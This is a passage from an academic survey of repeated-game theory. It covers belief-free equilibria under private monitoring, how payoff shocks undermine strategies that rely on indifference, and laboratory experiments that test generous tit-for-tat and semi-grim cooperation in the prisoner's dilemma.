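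Both players choose dove in odd periods and get 4. In even periods, a player chooses hawk for certain if his last signal was "hawk" and with probability 4/9 if it was "dove". Because one signal in ten is wrong, each player chooses hawk half the time. This is the mixed equilibrium of the stage game, and it gives each player 2.5. A player who chooses hawk in an odd period gains 1, but his opponent then almost certainly chooses hawk in the next period, which lowers his payoff in that period from 2.5 to about 1.17. The loss deters him at every discount factor δ above 0.8. In even periods, hawk and dove give the same immediate payoff and the choice has no later consequences, so the players are indifferent at every δ.

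Private payoff shocks would still destroy this equilibrium. Both players are certain to choose dove in odd periods, so each knows that a "hawk" signal is false. A player with even a slight preference between hawk and dove in the next period has no reason to base his choice on that signal. Cavounidis and colleagues leave open which equilibria survive when players face both payoff shocks and uncertainty about δ.

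### A general theorem about irrelevant information

Barton generalises the argument from payoff shocks. In his basic model, a player receives information, learns his private tastes and chooses an action, which leads to a consequence. The information affects neither his payoff from an action nor its consequence. His theorem is that if the player's tastes are "prevalent", the player's choice almost surely does not depend on the information.

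When the numbers of actions and consequences are finite, tastes are prevalent if the player's payoffs follow a probability density. No exact combination of payoffs can then have positive probability, but the payoffs may vary as little as one likes. With two actions, the payoffs are a point in the plane, and the player is indifferent only if that point falls on the line where the two payoffs are equal. A line has no area, so this has probability zero. For the general case, Barton considers the highest payoff the player can obtain, as a function of his tastes. This function is convex and has a kink wherever two choices tie for best. A convex function of finitely many variables has kinks only on a set of measure zero.

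To apply the theorem to repeated games, Barton assumes that part of each player's preferences changes independently every period and that the player learns this part at the start of the period. In any equilibrium, players then respond only to information related to what others will do. Matsushima assumed this principle in 1991, and Barton derives it from slight uncertainty about preferences.

In a belief-free equilibrium, each player's strategy must be optimal after every pair of histories. If player 1's tastes leave him only one best action against player 2's strategy at a given history of hers, he must therefore take that action after all of his own histories. Likewise, player 2's behaviour cannot depend on her history. Today's actions then have no effect on tomorrow's, so the players choose a stage-game equilibrium in every period.

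Barton's corollary also covers strategies that are belief-free only at the start of each block, such as those of Hörner and Olszewski. Under the corollary, players must choose a stage-game equilibrium in the first period of every block. The link between blocks is also at risk, because a player is willing to punish a bad record with a harsher plan only if the harsher and milder plans give him the same payoff. If his tastes slightly favour one plan, he chooses it regardless of the record.

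### Giving players a small reason to respond

Barton does not want to discard the results that rely on indifference. He suggests two changes that could make such behaviour compatible with private tastes: the signal could affect the player's payoff directly, or the player could learn something from it about his opponent's future behaviour.

A small grudge is an example of the first change. In Olszewski's game with δ = 0.9, q = 0.95 and shocks between −0.01 and 0.01, we assume that a player who has just seen a bad signal gains an extra 0.015 from defecting. We also assume that a defection lowers expected future payoff by 1.0125.

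- After a good signal, a player gains at most 1.01 by defecting, so he cooperates.
- After a bad signal, he gains 1.015 + z, so he defects if z is above −0.0025. This has probability 0.625.

When players punish bad signals with probability 0.625, a player who defects loses 2 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.625 = 1.0125, the amount we supposed. This calculation leaves out the tiny value of being able to act on future grudges. Almost every player now has a strict preference, and still nobody needs to know what the opponent has seen. A grudge somewhat larger than 0.015 also works, with slightly more frequent punishment, but one below about 0.0124 is too weak for shocks of this size.

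This answers the objection but requires a new assumption about tastes. Players cooperate because bad signals make them want to retaliate, a motive that the original game does not contain. This desire to retaliate can be very small only if the other random variations in taste are small too, because it must grow roughly in proportion to them.

The second change lets player 2's behaviour depend slightly on her own past actions, about which player 1's signals give him information. Suppose player 1 should defect with probability 0.2 after a good signal and 0.817 after a bad one. With the same shocks, he will do so if his payoff from defecting rather than cooperating is about 0.012 higher after a bad signal than after a good one. If player 2 defected last period with probability 0.2, he believes the chance that she defected is 83 per cent after a bad signal and 1 per cent after a good one. She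 can therefore give him the right incentives by making his payoff from defecting rather than cooperating about 0.015 higher when she has just defected than when she has just cooperated.

But player 1 now needs to estimate what player 2 did. His estimate depends on how likely she was to defect, and therefore on his own earlier actions and what she saw of them. Her behaviour needs a similar justification, which depends on her beliefs about him. Barton thinks that players can probably approximate belief-free equilibria in this way but says that constructing the approximations is "highly non-trivial". Even if they exist, they meet the objection only by making each player's choices depend on beliefs about the other, and the original strategies were simple because they did not require such beliefs.

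When signals are correlated, a player can also infer something about his opponent's future behaviour from his own signal. This information doesn't help him under Olszewski's strategy, but it can under the limited-memory strategies that Mailath and Morris studied for almost-public signals. When signals are almost public, a player who sees a bad signal is nearly certain that his opponent has seen it too and is about to punish, which can make him strictly prefer to punish as well. Heller notes that some of these equilibria are evolutionarily stable. Kandori's weakly belief-free equilibrium is also evolutionarily stable, because each player strictly prefers the prescribed action.

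These equilibria are not belief-free, and they avoid the objection only if the signals are correlated strongly enough. If the correlation is slight, a bad signal barely changes what a player expects from his opponent, so it gives him only a slight reason to punish, which private tastes can easily outweigh.

### The payoff set as an upper bound

Barton also suggests reading results based on indifference as an upper bound. As small shocks to a game shrink, its equilibria generally approach equilibria of the game without shocks. Anything that is impossible in equilibrium without shocks therefore remains impossible when the shocks are small enough.

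This gives little support to the payoff theorem of Ely and colleagues, because the bound comes from all equilibria of the original game, and belief-free equilibria are only some of them. In the trust game, player 1 gets at most 4/3 in a belief-free equilibrium, but Hörner and Olszewski's block strategies can bring both players close to 2. The limit of equilibria with shocks could also lie outside the belief-free set, because those equilibria need not be belief-free. In the prisoner's dilemma with almost perfect signals, the belief-free set already contains every payoff pair in the folk theorem, so using it as a bound excludes none of them.

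A related defence is that players lose very little by following the strategy. In the game with shocks between −0.01 and 0.01, a player whose opponent follows Olszewski's rule loses an average of 0.0025 per period by following it too instead of acting on his tastes. People might ignore such a small loss out of habit. But the habit must lead them to treat good and bad signals differently, and Barton thinks it is better described as a bias that depends on the signal, which brings the argument back to the grudge.

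### Strict incentives with communication

McLean, Obara and Postlewaite (2024), in *Uniformly Strict Equilibrium for Repeated Games with Private Monitoring and Communication*, avoid indifference from the start. In each period, the players act, receive private signals and then simultaneously send public messages. An equilibrium is uniformly strict if, after every history of messages, any relevant change in a player's action or message would lower his payoff by at least a fixed amount η, measured in units of one period's payoff. Sufficiently small payoff shocks then leave his behaviour unchanged.

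The method adapts self-generation for public signals by replacing the signals with the public messages. Each action and message must be better than the alternatives by at least η, and the players may not randomise. McLean and colleagues use this to characterise the payoffs that patient players can reach, and give conditions for a folk theorem. Broadly, the messages must reveal deviations that would otherwise be worthwhile and show who deviated. Each player must also prefer his own action by at least η, both where he gets his highest payoff and where the others hold him to his minimum.

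Olszewski's prisoner's dilemma meets the last condition for any η up to 1. A player gets his highest payoff of 3 by defecting against a cooperator and his minimum of 1 by defecting against a defector. In both cases, cooperating instead would lower his payoff by 1.

The strict incentive to send the right message is the main advance over the earlier theorems with communication, in which a player is typically indifferent between lying and telling the truth. Heller argues that such equilibria are neutrally stable, because the players have strict incentives when they act and are indifferent only about what to report. But a player with even slight ill will towards his partner would report a bad signal every time.

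Reporting truthfully can be strictly better for a player only if his signal helps him predict the others' messages. If a slump hits both him and his rival, he can expect the rival to report poor sales too, and the players can reward matching reports. With conditionally independent signals, he expects the same messages from the others whatever he has seen. The message that is best for him after a good signal is therefore also best after a bad one, so he cannot strictly prefer to report both truthfully.

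Uniformly strict equilibria therefore cannot sustain cooperation in the two-player prisoner's dilemma with independent signals, the case in which belief-free strategies first succeeded. Heller leaves open whether any other mechanism could produce stable cooperation there without communication. He points out that if none can, firms whose signals are nearly independent would have to communicate to collude, and competition authorities could concentrate on preventing that communication.

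## 2015 to the present: laboratory tests with human players

Belief-free strategies for the prisoner's dilemma make a numerical prediction that experiments can check. Suppose a player responds only to his latest signal. Call the difference between his probability of cooperating after a good signal and after a bad one the gap. His opponent is indifferent between cooperating and defecting only if

gap = G/[δ(2q − 1)L],

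where G is what a player gains by defecting and L is what he loses when the other player defects. In Olszewski's game G is 1, L is 2, and the gap is the punishment probability β. Players may cooperate often or rarely, but the gap must have this size, and it must shrink as signals become more accurate. Accurate signals expose more defections, so a milder response is enough to deter them.

Economists call a strategy of this kind generous tit-for-tat. Plain tit-for-tat copies the opponent's last observed action, while the generous version sometimes cooperates after a bad signal.

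In the experiments, volunteers play for money on computers, and after every round the game continues with a fixed probability. This probability takes the place of the discount factor δ, because players earn the next round's payoff only if the game continues.

### Semi-grim play when actions are visible

Most of the data come from experiments in which players see each other's actions. Breitmoser (2015), in *Cooperation, but No Reciprocity*, reanalysed four of them. His 2013 draft covers 18 treatments, 748 people and about 37,000 decisions, all from the second half of each experiment, when people had learned the game. On average, people cooperated about 90 per cent of the time after both players had cooperated, 10 per cent after both had defected and 30 per cent after only one had defected, and in the last case it usually made no clear difference which player had defected. Breitmoser calls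 this pattern semi-grim. Under tit-for-tat, by contrast, a lone defector would cooperate in the next round and the other player would defect.

Some belief-free equilibria are semi-grim. One treatment, from a 2009 experiment by John Duffy and Jack Ochs with 56 people, had a δ of 0.9 and the same payoffs as Olszewski's game after rescaling. The table compares the average behaviour with two belief-free equilibria that Breitmoser calculated.

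| Who cooperated in the last round | Observed probability of cooperating | Most cooperative semi-grim equilibrium | Semi-grim equilibrium that survives one type of payoff shock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| Only the other player | 0.37 | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| Only the player himself | 0.35 | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| Neither | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.13 |

In both equilibria, each defection by either player in the last round lowers a player's probability of cooperating by 1/(3δ), or 0.37. If player 1 defects, player 2 is less likely to cooperate in the next round. If she does defect, he loses 2, and her defection makes her less likely to cooperate in the round after that. After discounting, each further expected loss is one third of the previous one, so the total is 2 + 2/3 + 2/9 + … = 3. The expected loss from a defection is δ × 1/(3δ) × 3 = 1, which equals the gain from defecting.

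In the experiment, one defection lowered participants' probability of cooperating by about 0.57, and a second lowered it by only another 0.24.

The two steps in the equilibrium add up to 2/(3δ), which cannot exceed 1, so semi-grim belief-free equilibria exist only if δ is at least 2/3. Grim trigger, by contrast, is an equilibrium from δ = 1/2. Matthias Blonski, Peter Ockenfels and Giancarlo Spagnolo had already proposed the higher number in 2011 as the point at which people start to cooperate. For general payoffs their threshold is

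δ* = (T + P − S − R)/(T − S),

where R is the payoff from mutual cooperation, P from mutual defection, T from defecting alone and S from cooperating alone. They derived it from axioms about when cooperation should occur, without reference to any equilibrium strategy. Breitmoser proved that it is also the lowest δ at which a semi-grim belief-free equilibrium exists. In his data, the estimated frequency of cooperation in the first round is about 53 per cent at the threshold, 35 per cent when δ is 0.1 below it and 70 per cent when δ is 0.1 above.

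Semi-grim strategies also avoid part of the purification problem, because both players cooperate with the same probability even after only one of them has defected. Breitmoser showed that one such equilibrium survives payoff shocks with the distribution that experimental economists usually assume, although for almost all distributions none survives.

But people did not adjust their behaviour to δ as the semi-grim equilibrium requires. In Olszewski's game, the probability of cooperating after mutual cooperation should fall from 1 at δ = 2/3 to 0.87 at δ = 0.9, because more patient players need weaker incentives. Across the treatments, this probability instead rose with δ. People also played semi-grim on average in treatments below the threshold, where it is not an equilibrium.

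Breitmoser proposes that people above the threshold divide between three semi-grim equilibria, one of which is not belief-free. He estimates that about 30 per cent of players in the Duffy and Ochs treatment use each one. Together, the three give average probabilities of 0.96, 0.41 and 0.13, close to those observed, but three equilibria with freely estimated shares can fit many patterns.

### Perfect, public and private signals

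In *The Impact of Monitoring in Infinitely Repeated Games*, Aoyagi, Bhaskar and Fréchette (2019) compared how people play when they see each other's actions, see the same noisy signals, or receive private noisy signals. According to their 2015 draft, 206 people took part at New York University, each under only one type of monitoring. The game continued with probability 0.9 after each round, and noisy signals were independent and 90 per cent accurate. Expected payoffs were 42.2 points each for mutual cooperation and 19.8 each for mutual defection. If only one player defected, the defector expected 50.2 and the cooperator 11.8. The experimenters added random variation to payoffs under perfect monitoring too, so that the three conditions differed only in the information players received.

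People cooperated even when signals were private. In the last four games of each session, people cooperated in 46 per cent of rounds under both private and perfect monitoring, and in 58 per cent under public monitoring. In the first round, 61 per cent cooperated under private monitoring. Based on earlier experiments, Aoyagi and colleagues would expect a rate 26 percentage points lower in a one-shot game with the same payoffs.

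Here G is 8 and L is 30.4, so the predicted gap is 0.292 under perfect monitoring and 0.365 with noisy signals, public or private. The observed gaps were 0.354 under perfect monitoring, 0.249 under public and 0.295 under private. People therefore responded most strongly under perfect monitoring, where theory predicts the weakest response. This ordering is fragile, because in the second round alone the gap was smallest under perfect monitoring, at 0.181, compared with 0.236 under public and 0.305 under private.

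People also took their own last action into account, which generous tit-for-tat ignores.

| Player's own last action and signal | Cooperation, perfect monitoring | Public | Private |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperated, good signal | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Cooperated, bad signal | 0.41 | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| Defected, good signal | 0.22 | 0.47 | 0.35 |
| Defected, bad signal | 0.11 | 0.14 | 0.11 |

Belief-free strategies can also depend on a player's own last action. In this game the gap must then be the same after cooperating as after defecting, because the opponent gains 8 from defecting in either case. Under private monitoring, the observed gap was 0.45 after cooperating and 0.25 after defecting.

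When players' choices depend on their own previous action, punishments also last longer, so the overall gap can understate how much a player loses by defecting. By the simple formula, a gap of 0.295 means a defector loses about 6.5 points, less than the 8 he gains. But against an imaginary partner who followed the averages in the last column, a player would earn about 33 points per round by always cooperating and about 28 by always defecting. This comparison may overstate the punishment, because the column combines different people, and some of those who had just defected were habitual defectors.

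Aoyagi and colleagues estimated which strategies people used under private monitoring. The most common was permanent defection, at 27 per cent. About 20 per cent used a rule of cooperating unless a running score was negative. The score rises by one point with each good signal and falls by one with each bad signal, within limits of −2 and 2. Another 10 per cent defected forever, but only after three consecutive rounds with a bad signal or a defection of their own. The last two rules depend on more than the latest signal, and players following them usually don't defect in response to an isolated bad one.

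Later experiments suggest that the effect of private signals depends on the payoffs. Xu and Zheng (2024), in *Private Monitoring Revisited*, found that public signals led to more cooperation than private ones only when cooperation was costly relative to its benefits. In an experiment by Sebastian Fehrler and co-authors, cooperation under noisy monitoring was stable only if players could communicate before every round. Players used this communication to exchange private information, as the theories with communication assume.

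### When signals become less accurate

Kayaba, Matsushima and Toyama (2020), in *Accuracy and retaliation in repeated games with imperfect private monitoring*, tested how the gap changes with signal accuracy. Their 2019 draft describes an experiment with 224 students at the University of Tokyo. Half received private signals that were 90 per cent accurate, and the other half received signals that were 70 per cent accurate. Each student played five repeated games, which continued with probability 29/30 after every round. Mutual cooperation gave each player 60 points and mutual defection gave each 15. If only one player defected, the defector got 70 points and the other player got 5.

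Defecting therefore gains a player 10 points, and the other player's defection costs him 55. The predicted gaps are

10/(55 × 29/30 × 0.8) = 0.235 at 90 per cent accuracy, and

10/(55 × 29/30 × 0.4) = 0.470 at 70 per cent accuracy.

The table sets them beside the observed behaviour.

| | 90 per cent accurate | 70 per cent accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperation in all rounds | 0.845 | 0.598 |
| Cooperation after a good signal | 0.924 | 0.726 |
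| Cooperation after a bad signal | 0.560 | 0.437 |
| Observed gap | 0.365 | 0.289 |
| Predicted gap | 0.235 | 0.470 |

The gap should have doubled when accuracy fell, but it shrank slightly. A player gained 10 points by defecting at either accuracy. If people responded only to the latest signal, the gaps imply that he also lost about 15.5 points at the higher accuracy and 6.1 at the lower one. At 70 per cent accuracy, a player who cared only about money should therefore always have defected, yet people cooperated in 60 per cent of rounds.

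Cooperative people see more good signals, so they may count too heavily in these averages. When Kayaba and colleagues gave each person equal weight, the gaps were 0.297 and 0.247. This brought the first much closer to the prediction but moved the second even further from it. In an earlier experiment with signals that were 90 and 60 per cent accurate, Matsushima and Toyama also found a stronger response to the more accurate signals.

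Kayaba and colleagues then estimated individual strategies from the last three games. They classified 53 per cent of people at the higher accuracy and 59 per cent at the lower one as using some form of generous tit-for-tat that responds to signals. Only 13 per cent at the higher accuracy and 5 per cent at the lower had roughly the gap that equilibrium requires. At 70 per cent accuracy, 64 per cent of people responded too weakly or not at all, and 9 per cent responded too strongly.

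The estimates show no sign that people made up for poor signals by collecting more of them before reacting, as players do in Matsushima's review blocks. An estimated 38 per cent of people used strategies of waiting for several bad signals when accuracy was higher, and 21 per cent did when it was lower.

### Do individuals randomise?

These estimates come from a method that Pedro Dal Bó and Guillaume Fréchette introduced in 2011. The researcher lists possible strategies and assumes that each person follows one of them throughout, apart from occasional errors. The researcher then calculates the share of people using each strategy and the error rate that make the observed choices most likely.

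The method can find only strategies that the researchers list. Aoyagi and colleagues listed 15 strategies, none of them randomised, so they had to count any deliberate randomisation as error. Under private monitoring, their estimates imply that people departed from the strategy the method assigned them 15 per cent of the time. Kayaba and colleagues included dozens of randomised strategies and estimated error rates of about 2 and 5 per cent. But they left out semi-grim strategies, so they could not tell whether people who appeared to follow generous tit-for-tat were also responding to their own past actions.

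A strategy with longer memory can also look like randomisation. Suppose a player defects only after two bad signals in a row, his opponent always cooperates, and signals are 70 per cent accurate. The signal before a bad one is also bad 30 per cent of the time, so he defects after 30 per cent of bad signals. A player who forgives each bad signal at random with probability 0.7 defects just as often. Researchers can distinguish the two players only by the order of the signals before each defection, and a ten-round game contains on average fewer than one pair of consecutive bad signals. They therefore have to combine evidence across many games and people.

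The semi-grim averages could also come from a population in which nobody randomises. If, after a lone defection, half the players always repeated their own last action and the other half always copied their opponent's, defectors and victims would each cooperate half the time on average. Breitmoser tested this possibility by comparing semi-grim with five other types of strategy, including some that could together produce the same average. Semi-grim accounted for most people in 15 of the 18 treatments and for at least 80 per cent in 12.

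The distinction matters for belief-free equilibrium because, if different people follow different fixed rules, a player can learn from his signals which kind of opponent he faces. His best action may then depend on his beliefs, as it did in Sekiguchi's mixture of grim trigger and permanent defection. People do seem able to form such beliefs. In *Beliefs in Repeated Games*, Aoyagi, Fréchette and Yuksel asked people what they expected their opponents to do and found the answers generally accurate, although beliefs about opponents' strategies varied widely from person to person.

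Later work supports both individual randomisation and a mixture of types. Backhaus and Breitmoser (2024), in *Individual Strategy Choice in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, reanalysed 12 experiments and found three types of people. Defectors nearly always defect, while cautious and strong cooperators both play semi-grim but differ in how often they cooperate in the first round. Backhaus and Breitmoser (2021), in *Inequity Aversion and Limited Foresight in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, reported that the shares of the three types vary with payoffs and δ, but the strategies do not. In a belief-free equilibrium, the cooperation probabilities must change with payoffs and δ, so stable semi-grim strategies are evidence for randomisation but against the precise indifference the theory requires.

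Romero and Rosokha (2023), in *Mixed Strategies in the Indefinitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, had people specify their strategies directly, including any randomisation, instead of inferring them from choices. A majority chose mixed strategies, but over time their strategies became less mixed and moved towards tit-for-tat, grim trigger and permanent defection.

Knowing exactly how likely people are to cooperate after each signal would not explain why they retaliate, because someone who is indifferent and someone who resents a bad signal may defect equally often after one. Changing the signal's accuracy can help separate these explanations, since only indifference requires the gap between cooperation rates after good and bad signals to change by a known amount. Kayaba and colleagues interpret the small change they observed as a sign that people have motives for retaliation other than money.
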